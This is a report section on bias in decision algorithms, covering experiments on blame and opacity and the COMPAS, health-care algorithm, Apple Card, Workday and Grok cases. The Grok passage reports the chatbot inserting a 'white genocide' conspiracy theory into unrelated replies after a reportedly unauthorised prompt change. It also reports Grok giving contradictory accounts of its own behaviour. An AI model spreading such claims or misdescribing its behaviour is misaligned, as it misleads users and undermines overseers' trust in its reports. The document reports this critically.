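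Mok and colleagues also conclude that people punish a model more than a person specifically for biased mistakes. Ratings of the model and the analyst were similar until the first mistake, then fell further for the model, but this difference was clear only in the version with biased mistakes. After one mistake, though, participants could hardly have known that the mistakes followed a pattern. With about 45 people in each of the four groups, the difference between biased and unbiased mistakes could easily be less reliable than the overall preference for the analyst.

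Other evidence suggests that people are less likely to notice bias in a program than in a person. In *Can algorithms legitimize discrimination?* (2021), Bonezzi and Ostinelli found that people expected an algorithm to apply the same rules to everyone regardless of who they were, and were therefore less inclined to see bias when its decisions led to unequal outcomes. They were also less willing to act against outcomes that might be discriminatory. Members of stigmatised groups had the same expectation.

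The two results conflict, perhaps because the participants had different information. Mok and colleagues revealed whether each applicant had really repaid, so participants could easily see the model's mistakes. Someone who sees only that a program accepts fewer women has to decide whether the program is biased or the women were less qualified, and people who believe programs are neutral would be more likely to conclude that the women were less qualified. If this explanation is right, a reputation for neutrality can protect a biased program until people see it make mistakes.

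Rejected applicants are in a worse position than the participants in either study, because each usually sees only one decision. Carey Morewedge, who studies how people recognise bias, says in Boston University's *Can the Bias in Algorithms Help Us See Our Own?* that bias is hard to prove in a single hiring decision. But building an algorithm means adding up many decisions, which can reveal a pattern nobody could see in any one of them.

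### Changing what people know about a system

*Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) directly tests whether opacity reduces blame by describing the same decision with and without an explanation, in three studies with 1,153 participants. In the first, an AI system rejects Taylor's application for a job as a software developer. One group read no explanation, another read that Taylor lacked experience, and a third read that the system had rejected Taylor because she is a woman. All three groups then rated how much blame the system, its developer and the company that used it deserved.

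People blamed the developer and the company about as much when the system gave no reason as when it cited a lack of experience, but they blamed both more when the stated reason was Taylor's gender. The type of explanation accounted for 17% of the variation in blame for the developer, 8% for the company and only about 1% for the system, an effect that could be due to chance. Two further studies, about a hospital's system for deciding which emergency patients to treat first, gave broadly similar results, though the hospital's share of the blame depended more on whether the patient died than on the reason the system gave.

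Lima and colleagues treat this as a challenge to the hope that explanations will help people hold someone responsible. It also indicates how opacity could protect a biased system. If a company's program rejected women for being women, these results suggest that people would blame the company less if the rejections came with no explanation than if they came with the true one. An innocent but false explanation would reduce blame just as much as giving none. Opacity would then reduce blame only by hiding the bias, so the effect would disappear once an audit found it. The experiment is limited because a real system's output seldom states that the system discriminates, and the output of the biased models in the résumé audits never did.

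Many participants refused to blame a machine at all, often because people had programmed it. Those who did blame it didn't blame the developer any less, and if anything blamed the developer slightly more. This is evidence against the fear that blaming a program reduces the blame placed on people.

What people hear about the *cause* of a bias matters as well. Sarial-Abi and Giannetti (2026), in *Like Human, Like Algorithm*, studied members of groups that discrimination law protects. Their participants read about an organisation whose algorithm had disadvantaged their own group. In some versions the researchers named the source of the discrimination, and in others, as they describe it, the source was unknown. Participants rated the organisation on a scale from 1 to 7, where higher is more favourable:

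| Participants and case | Named source | Rating with named source | Rating with unknown source |
|---|---|---|---|
| African Americans; a hospital's face recognition | Unrepresentative training data | 3.24 | 4.04 |
| African Americans; car insurance premiums | A proxy, meaning a feature that stands in for race | 1.81 | 2.34 |
| Women; a university's course offers | A statistical rule based on past facts about the group | 4.66 | 4.11 |

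The hospital ratings measure willingness to recommend the hospital and the others measure general attitude, so only the two figures within a row are comparable. People judged the hospital and the insurer less harshly when the cause of the bias was unknown, but judged the university more harshly. Sarial-Abi and Giannetti think that unrepresentative data and proxies remind people of human stereotyping, while a statistical rule seems objective. So an organisation that blames its training data may attract more criticism, because people may see the choice of data as somebody's fault. The researchers are worried that people reacted favourably to a statistical rule, since the women in that case were no less disadvantaged.

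These experiments concern what people know about one decision or one cause. They don't show whether the public would react differently to a readable formula and an unreadable network if the two discriminated to the same extent and differed only in how easy they were to understand. Comparing a person with a program can't settle this, because they differ in many other ways.

### Why human decisions seem easier to understand

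People who compare a program with a person also tend to overestimate how well they understand the person. In *The Human Black-Box*, Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner used a method from research on the illusion of explanatory depth, the tendency to think that we understand how something works until we have to explain it. They asked participants to rate, from 1 to 7, how well they understood how a judge, a recruiter or a radiologist makes a decision, or how an algorithm makes the same decision. Half had to explain the process in detail before giving their rating.

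| Decision | Human, no explanation first | Algorithm, no explanation first | Human, after explaining | Algorithm, after explaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging the risk of reoffending | 5.35 | 3.96 | 3.22 | 3.03 |
| Assessing video interviews | 5.92 | 4.15 | 3.74 | 2.94 |
| Diagnosing disease from scans | 4.69 | 3.17 | 2.94 | 2.61 |

In every case, having to explain the process lowered people's confidence that they understood it, but much more when a human made the decision. Ratings fell by 2.2 points for the recruiter and 1.2 for the algorithm. Much of the apparent advantage of human decisions was therefore an illusion, though people still rated the recruiter as somewhat easier to understand.

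Bonezzi and colleagues think this happens because people imagine how they would make the decision themselves and assume that another person does the same. To test this, they told some participants that ordinary people find it easy to predict reoffending, and told others that it is very difficult. Having to explain the judge's process lowered confidence in understanding the judge by 1.38 points in the first group but by only 0.48 in the second, because the second group had been less confident to begin with. The same information made no clear difference for the algorithm. In another experiment, about recruiting, the illusion also led people to trust human decisions more.

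Edward Felten points out that human decisions are opaque too, but people can fail to question a recruiter's prejudice because they assume they know how recruiters think. Bonezzi and colleagues also found that people demand less transparency from human decision-makers than from algorithms. If opacity protects biased decisions by discouraging questions, it may protect human decisions more than algorithmic ones.

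### When people take on a model's bias

Many institutions leave the final decision to a person, partly to guard against biased programs. This works only if the person notices the bias and resists it. In one experiment, 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany received recommendations from either a fair AI system or a discriminatory one. They were equally likely to follow either system, and their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. The fair system reduced gender bias in the final decisions, but not bias by nationality.

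This is a reason to question the tendency to hold the human member of a team responsible. A recruiter who approves a biased model's list has taken part in the discrimination and can fairly be asked to explain it. But replacing that recruiter would probably achieve little, since the professionals in the experiment followed the discriminatory system as readily as the fair one.

People can also carry a model's bias into their own judgement. The neuroscientists Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot asked participants to judge whether groups of faces were more happy or more sad on average. The first participants leaned slightly towards "sad". A neural network trained on their answers had a stronger bias in the same direction, and new participants who saw the network's answers gradually became more biased too. They often underestimated how much it had influenced them. In another experiment, Glickman and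 Sharot showed participants Stable Diffusion's pictures of financial managers, most of which showed white men. Afterwards, participants were more likely to pick a white man as the person who looked like a financial manager.

Judging faces differs greatly from making hiring decisions, and a shift seen in the laboratory may not last. But if something similar happens at work, it makes the sources of bias even harder to separate. Suppose a firm's recruiters favour men by 2 percentage points, and a model trained on their decisions favours men by 6. If working with the model moves the recruiters halfway towards it, they will favour men by 4 points. The firm will record these as human decisions, and the next model will learn from them. An auditor who compares that model with its training data will find the skew already in the data, and may also find it in the recruiters when testing them without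 the model. Neither check would reveal that half of the recruiters' skew came from the earlier model, which had itself learned to favour men from the recruiters.

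## Biased systems in use: what courts, regulators and researchers could establish

Unlike experimenters, who can decide what to vary and what to keep fixed, journalists, regulators and courts have to start with a system that already affects people and work with whatever records they can get. They have done so in five well-known disputes since 2016, four about programs that score or sort people and one about a chatbot.

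### COMPAS

COMPAS, the commercial tool that Chouldechova examined, scores defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of committing another crime. Its maker, Northpointe, calculates the scores from 137 questions, which defendants answer or officials fill in from criminal records. None of the questions asks about race, but some ask whether a parent ever went to prison or how many friends take illegal drugs. Judges in several American states see the scores before sentencing. *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016) describes a Wisconsin man who had stolen a lawnmower and some tools. The prosecutor recommended a year in the county jail, and the defence agreed. The judge said the man's scores were about as bad as they could be and gave him two years in state prison.

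Angwin and colleagues, reporters at the non-profit news organisation ProPublica, alleged that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe told them roughly what went into the formula but kept the calculations secret, so they studied the results. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains that they chose Broward County, Florida, partly because the state has strong open-records laws. The sheriff's office gave them the scores of 18,610 people, which they matched to public criminal records by name and date of birth to check who had been arrested again within two years.

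| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share arrested again | 51% | 39% |
| Of those not arrested again, share with a medium or high score | 45% | 23% |
| Of those arrested again, share with a low score | 28% | 48% |
| Of those with a medium or high score, share arrested again | 63% | 59% |

The second and third rows support the reporters. Among people who were not re-arrested, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have a medium or high score. Northpointe rejected the analysis in a letter, and Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, three researchers from outside the company, also disputed it in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*. The last row is their best evidence, because it indicates that a medium or high score meant about the same thing for both groups. Since the two groups had different rates of re-arrest, an imperfect tool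 could hardly have done well on all of these measures at once.

The disparity was real, but its cause remained unknown. When the reporters compared defendants of the same age, sex, criminal history and later record, COMPAS was still 45% more likely to give a Black defendant a medium or high score. The questionnaire doesn't ask about race, so the difference must have come through the answers to other questions. Tim Brennan, a founder of Northpointe, said it was difficult to build a score without items that can correlate with race, such as poverty and joblessness, and that leaving them out made the score less accurate. His explanation points to the choice of questions, but nobody outside the company knew the weights, so outsiders couldn't work out how much each question contributed.

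The outcome may also be skewed, because it records arrests rather than crimes. If police patrol one neighbourhood more heavily, they will arrest more of its residents for the same behaviour. A tool that predicts arrests would then rate those residents as riskier, and many of these ratings would count as correct in a test like ProPublica's, which also uses arrests.

### Secrecy in court: *State v. Loomis*

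Less than two months after the article appeared, Wisconsin's highest court decided whether a judge could use a risk score with a secret formula in sentencing. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing a police officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors believed he had also driven the car in a shooting, which he denied. COMPAS rated him high risk on all three scales. The trial judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record and the risk assessment. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five under supervision.

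Loomis argued that he had a right to a sentence based on accurate information, and that he couldn't check the accuracy of a score whose formula was a trade secret. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin ruled against him in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). It reasoned that he could verify the report's 21 questions and answers about his criminal history and argue that other information proved the score wrong.

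Checking the answers doesn't test the formula, though. If COMPAS gave too much weight to early arrests, the score could be misleading even if every answer were correct. The two sides also disagreed about how COMPAS used a defendant's sex. Loomis believed the formula treated it as a risk factor, while the state said COMPAS only compared men with other men and women with other women.

The court did restrict the use of the scores. Judges may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and must explain which other factors support the sentence. Any report that contains a score must also warn the judge that:

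- the company has kept the weights and calculations secret;
- the scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals;
- some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk;
- nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population;
- its developers intended it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

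The warning about race gives a judge little to act on because it doesn't indicate how large the skew might be or whether it affects the particular defendant. A judge who ignores the warning leaves any bias in place, while one who takes it seriously has to guess how much to discount the score.

Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but wrote that the court's "lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem". The justices had repeatedly asked both lawyers how the tool worked and received few answers. The court had also refused Northpointe's request to submit a brief, which Abrahamson called a mistake. She cites a study in which a model using only four facts about a prisoner (sex, age, age at first arrest and number of earlier arrests) performed as well as COMPAS, so the secrecy may not have brought any gain in accuracy.

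The court upheld the sentence partly because the trial judge said afterwards that it would have been the same without the score. He may be right, but at sentencing he had listed the risk assessment among his reasons, and nobody can test what sentence he would have given without it. The ruling also left the question of racial bias open, because Loomis had challenged the score's secrecy, its reliance on group data and its use of gender. No one was held responsible for the disparity ProPublica had measured.

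### The health-care algorithm

Researchers established much more about a program that American hospitals and insurers use to choose patients for extra care. The program gives each patient a risk score based on the previous year's insurance claims. Patients in the top 3% automatically qualify for additional appointments and help from dedicated nurses. The program refers other patients above the 55th percentile to their doctor, who decides whether they should receive the extra care. By industry estimates, tools of this type cover about 200 million people a year.

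For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues had data that most outside investigators lack: the program's inputs, its scores, the outcome it was trained to predict, and the patients' later medical records. The data came from one large academic hospital and covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients.

They found that Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and White patients had 3.8. Laboratory results also showed more severe diabetes, high blood pressure and anaemia among Black patients at a given score. The program did not use race as an input.

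The researchers traced the gap to the outcome that the program predicted. The program was meant to find the patients with the greatest medical needs, but its developers had trained it to predict how much each patient would cost. It predicted cost almost equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients later cost an average of $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But the health system spent $1,801 less a year on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so a Black patient had to be considerably sicker than a White patient to reach the same predicted cost.

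To test this explanation, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new programs in the same way on the same kind of data, and changed only the outcome. They then looked at the 3% of patients whom each program rated highest:

| Outcome the program predicts | Share of the top 3% who are Black | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
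| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients. Kleinberg and colleagues recommend this kind of experiment for an unreadable program, and it worked without anyone interpreting the program's internal calculations.

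The paper's best-known estimate is larger, with the share of Black patients among those selected automatically rising from 17.7% to 46.5% if the bias were removed. It comes from a simulation in which the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The simulation used illnesses that doctors recorded during the year the program was predicting. No real program has that information in advance, so 26.7% is probably a better guide to what predicting a different outcome could achieve.

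As with text A and tuning X, the bias depended on two causes together, the developers' choice of cost as the outcome and hospitals' unequal spending on equally sick patients. Cost would have been a fair measure of need if spending had been equal, and the unequal spending would have done much less harm if the developers had chosen illness as the outcome. The spending records accurately reflected a history in which Black patients received less care. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for this, including transport, work, mistrust of the health system and doctors' prejudices, but their data can't separate the effects of each. They did identify the choice of cost as the decision that brought the inequality into the program, which was enough to repair much of the damage.

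The doctors who made the final choice for many patients corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who joined the programme of extra care, 19.2% were Black. Among patients with similar scores, choosing at random would have produced 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health would have produced 26.9%. Oversight by professionals also failed to prevent discrimination in the Italian and German experiment.

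When the researchers contacted the company that made the program, it repeated their analysis on its own data on nearly 3.7 million patients. By one measure, Black patients in that data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A new version that predicted a mixture of health and cost reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The paper doesn't name the company or accuse anyone of prejudice, and it describes predicting cost as a reasonable choice that much of the industry had made. The company took practical responsibility by helping to develop a fix.

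### Apple Card

The dispute over Apple's credit card began in November 2019, when a technology entrepreneur tweeted that the card's issuer, Goldman Sachs, had offered him 20 times as much credit as his wife, although they filed joint tax returns. One of Apple's co-founders reported a similar difference in his marriage. The entrepreneur blamed a "black box" algorithm, and a customer service agent couldn't explain the decision to him.

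Unlike the couples, the New York State Department of Financial Services could demand records. For its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021), it reviewed several thousand pages of documents, interviewed people who had complained, and statistically analyzed nearly 400,000 applications from New York. It found neither intentional discrimination nor an unlawful difference in outcomes. Men and women with equivalent credit characteristics had received similar results.

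The bank could also explain its decision about every person who had complained to the regulator. Many of these people had assumed that spouses who share their money must qualify for the same credit, but lenders assess each person's own credit history. In some couples, only one spouse was named on the mortgage, or one had several credit cards and the other had one.

Opacity did not protect the bank from criticism. The couples could see a large difference between husband and wife and could not rule out bias as the cause. American law required the bank to give reasons when it refused credit but not when it offered a low limit, and the bank made customers wait six months before they could appeal. The regulator criticised this lack of transparency and thought better explanations could have reduced the confusion. Goldman Sachs dropped the waiting period, and the card's website began to explain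 which information the bank uses. The bank also raised the limits of the two women in the original complaints within days, but this does not show whether the first decisions were biased.

The regulator's finding covers a narrower question than many of the people tweeting had in mind. Suppose men's credit limits average $10,000 and women's average $8,000, but men and women with the same income and credit history get the same limit. An analysis that compares only people with equivalent credit characteristics will find no gap, despite the $2,000 difference in averages. The regulator acknowledged that credit histories can reflect past discrimination. For instance, payday lenders, who make small, expensive short-term loans, don't usually report repaid loans, but unpaid ones often appear in credit reports. People who rely on these loans because there are few banks nearby can therefore damage their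 credit records by defaulting but usually can't improve them by repaying.

The report also gives no numerical results from its statistical analysis, so readers can't tell how small a gap the analysis could have detected. They have to trust the regulator, as they would under de Laat's proposal.

### Mobley v. Workday

Workday sells software that many employers use to handle job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who says he has anxiety and depression, sued the company in February 2023. In *Derek Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2025), the US District Court for the Northern District of California summarises his claim that Workday's AI-based recommendation system discriminated by race, age and disability. Four other people over 40 joined him and say they applied for hundreds of jobs through Workday and were rejected almost every time.

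A long list of rejections is weak evidence of bias on its own. If each application independently has a 2% chance of success, about 13% of people who send 100 applications will be rejected every time (0.98 to the power of 100). To establish a skew against older applicants, the plaintiffs would have to compare the results of older and younger applicants with similar qualifications, using records that Workday and its customers hold.

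The court first had to decide whether Workday could be responsible. Mobley doesn't allege that Workday was his employer, and employers could reply that they had relied on its software. The court allowed him to argue that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. On this theory, a company that takes over part of an employer's hiring can be liable for discrimination in it. According to the law firm Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), the court wanted partly to avoid loopholes in liability, and the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law supported Mobley's theory. If the theory succeeds, a vendor will find it much harder to pass responsibility to other companies.

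In May 2025 the court let the age claim go forward as a collective action, which other applicants aged 40 or over could join. Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) notes that the group may include millions of people. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) describes the standard as a "low bar", which Mobley met by sufficiently alleging that one common policy, the use of Workday's system to score or screen applicants, had affected them all. The ruling was not a finding of discrimination. The court then authorised a notice to potential members, who had until 7 March 2026 to join. Applicants learn from such a notice that they may have a claim, but not how or why the software ranked them as it did.

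Workday also argued in January 2026, according to HR Dive, that the federal law on age discrimination doesn't protect job applicants from "disparate impact", meaning a neutral practice that harms one group more than another. Applicants can prove disparate impact without knowing what anyone at Workday intended, which matters a great deal when a system is secret. Without that kind of claim, they would have to prove deliberate discrimination, and they would have even less access to the evidence for it.

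In June 2026, Judge Rita Lin ruled that Workday must also face claims under California law (Claims Journal, *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, 2026). Workday had argued that the state's law didn't cover its screening of people outside California for jobs outside California. At a hearing that month, Lin called this position "odd" because it seemed to expose the company to the laws of all 50 states and of other countries (Law360, *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*). These rulings settled who may sue and under which laws, but more than three years after Mobley sued, they had not established that the software was biased or where a bias might have come from.

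### Grok and its system prompt

On 14 May 2025, Grok, a chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, began bringing up the conspiracy theory of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) reports that one question came from a baseball podcast asking for a player's statistics. Grok seemed normal again by the next day.

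Users could see the skew immediately but not its source. Grok might have learned the claims from posts on X, post-training might have rewarded them, or someone might have written an instruction to mention them. Asking the chatbot didn't help, because a language model can produce an explanation of its behavior whether or not it is true. Grok replied to the broadcaster CNBC that nobody had programmed it to promote such ideas, according to eWeek. *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* quotes another reply, in which Grok claimed that its system prompt instructed it to accept the "white genocide" story as real.

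xAI then announced that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's system prompt at about 3:15 that morning, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The person had bypassed the company's review of such changes, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports. If xAI's account is right, the behaviour had nothing to do with training data. It came from a person who had decided what Grok should say.

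The timing gave users a clue to the cause, since a tendency learned in training would probably not have appeared overnight and vanished a day later. But a new version of the model could also have changed its behaviour suddenly. A subtler instruction, such as one telling Grok to describe one party's economic record slightly more favourably whenever the subject came up, would have given users no obvious reason to suspect the prompt instead of the training text.

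xAI's statement left a good deal unexplained. The company didn't disclose who had made the change or exactly what it said. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that it also didn't say what had happened to the staff involved. Grok had questioned the number of people killed in the Holocaust at around the same time, and xAI had not clarified whether the same change was responsible when The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) covered the story. The company had blamed an unauthorised change for another incident in February.

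Blaming one employee also draws attention away from the company, which was responsible for a review process that an employee could bypass. xAI promised stricter checks and published Grok's system prompts on GitHub. Outsiders can now check those prompts for political instructions, though this only helps if the published prompts are the ones in use. The prompts can't reveal a bias that came from the training text or from post-training.

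### Secrecy, access and responsibility

| Case | Main evidence | Source of the skew | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Public records of scores and arrests | Not established | Nobody held responsible; Wisconsin judges receive warnings |
| Health-care algorithm | Inputs, scores, costs and medical records | Cost as the outcome, together with unequal spending | The maker helped to develop a repair |
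| Apple Card | Bank records and data on applications | No unlawful skew found | No violation found; criticism of customer service and transparency |
| Workday | Applicants' accounts of their rejections | Not established | The vendor must face the claims |
| Grok | The company's statement | A changed system prompt, according to xAI | xAI blamed an unnamed employee |

Secrecy was the main obstacle in every case. COMPAS's maker wouldn't share its formula, and Grok's new instruction was presumably ordinary text that anyone could have understood. Goldman Sachs could explain its decisions to a regulator but hadn't explained them to its customers. The health-care algorithm may have been hard to read, but nobody needed to read it to establish its bias. These cases support the distinction between secret and unreadable systems and suggest that institutions could disclose much more than they do.

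These cases are less informative about models whose workings people can't read. Grok is the only chatbot among them, and its problem reportedly came from its instructions, the one part of the system that people write in plain language. No similar instructions would explain GPT-3.5-turbo's preference for White names.

What investigators could establish depended on the kind of access they had. With scores and later arrests, they could show a disparity in COMPAS but not explain it. Obermeyer and colleagues could explain the bias they found because they also knew what the program predicted and could train new versions to predict something else. Access came from an open-records law, a hospital's cooperation or a regulator's legal powers, none of which an ordinary applicant can count on. The public got only what the company chose to disclose about Grok.

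In these cases, knowing the cause of a bias made little difference to who had to answer for it. Obermeyer and colleagues had the best evidence of a cause, and they blamed nobody. The cause of any bias in Workday's software is unknown, but the company still has to defend itself in court because discrimination law allows some claims about unequal results without proof of how they arose. This is evidence against the opacity argument's claim that nobody is answerable when the cause is unknown, though Workday may still win.

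### Why known cases are a selected sample

Any collection of famous cases leaves out the biases that nobody discovered. Suppose 100 systems are biased. Outsiders can test 50 of them, and the owners keep the other 50 secret. Investigators find the bias in 40 of the systems they can test and in only 2 of the secret ones. Bias has then stayed hidden in 48 of the 50 secret systems, but the public, which knows only of the 42 discovered cases, might conclude that bias usually comes to light. We therefore can't use the known cases alone to estimate how often opacity hides bias.

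The five cases reflect this kind of selection. ProPublica investigated a place where the law gave it access to records, and Obermeyer and colleagues call their data a rare opportunity, because large-scale algorithms are usually proprietary. The Apple Card complaints came from people with an audience, and most of those who wrote to the regulator had previously had little trouble getting credit. Grok's replies were so irrelevant to the questions that they were easy to notice. A similar skew in a little-known lender's decisions, or in a chatbot's answers about a subject where some bias seems normal, might never have attracted an investigation. Selection can also work in the other direction, as when the Apple Card became famous as a case of bias although the regulator found no unlawful discrimination.

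Some biases stay unknown because nobody looks for them. New York State began to use COMPAS for people on probation in 2001 and published a full statistical evaluation in 2012. The study covered more than 16,000 people and reported that the tool was 71% accurate, but it didn't compare results by race. A spokeswoman told ProPublica that the study had only tested whether the tool suited the state's probation population. New York didn't need Northpointe's formula to compare results by race, since ProPublica did so in Florida using scores and later arrests.
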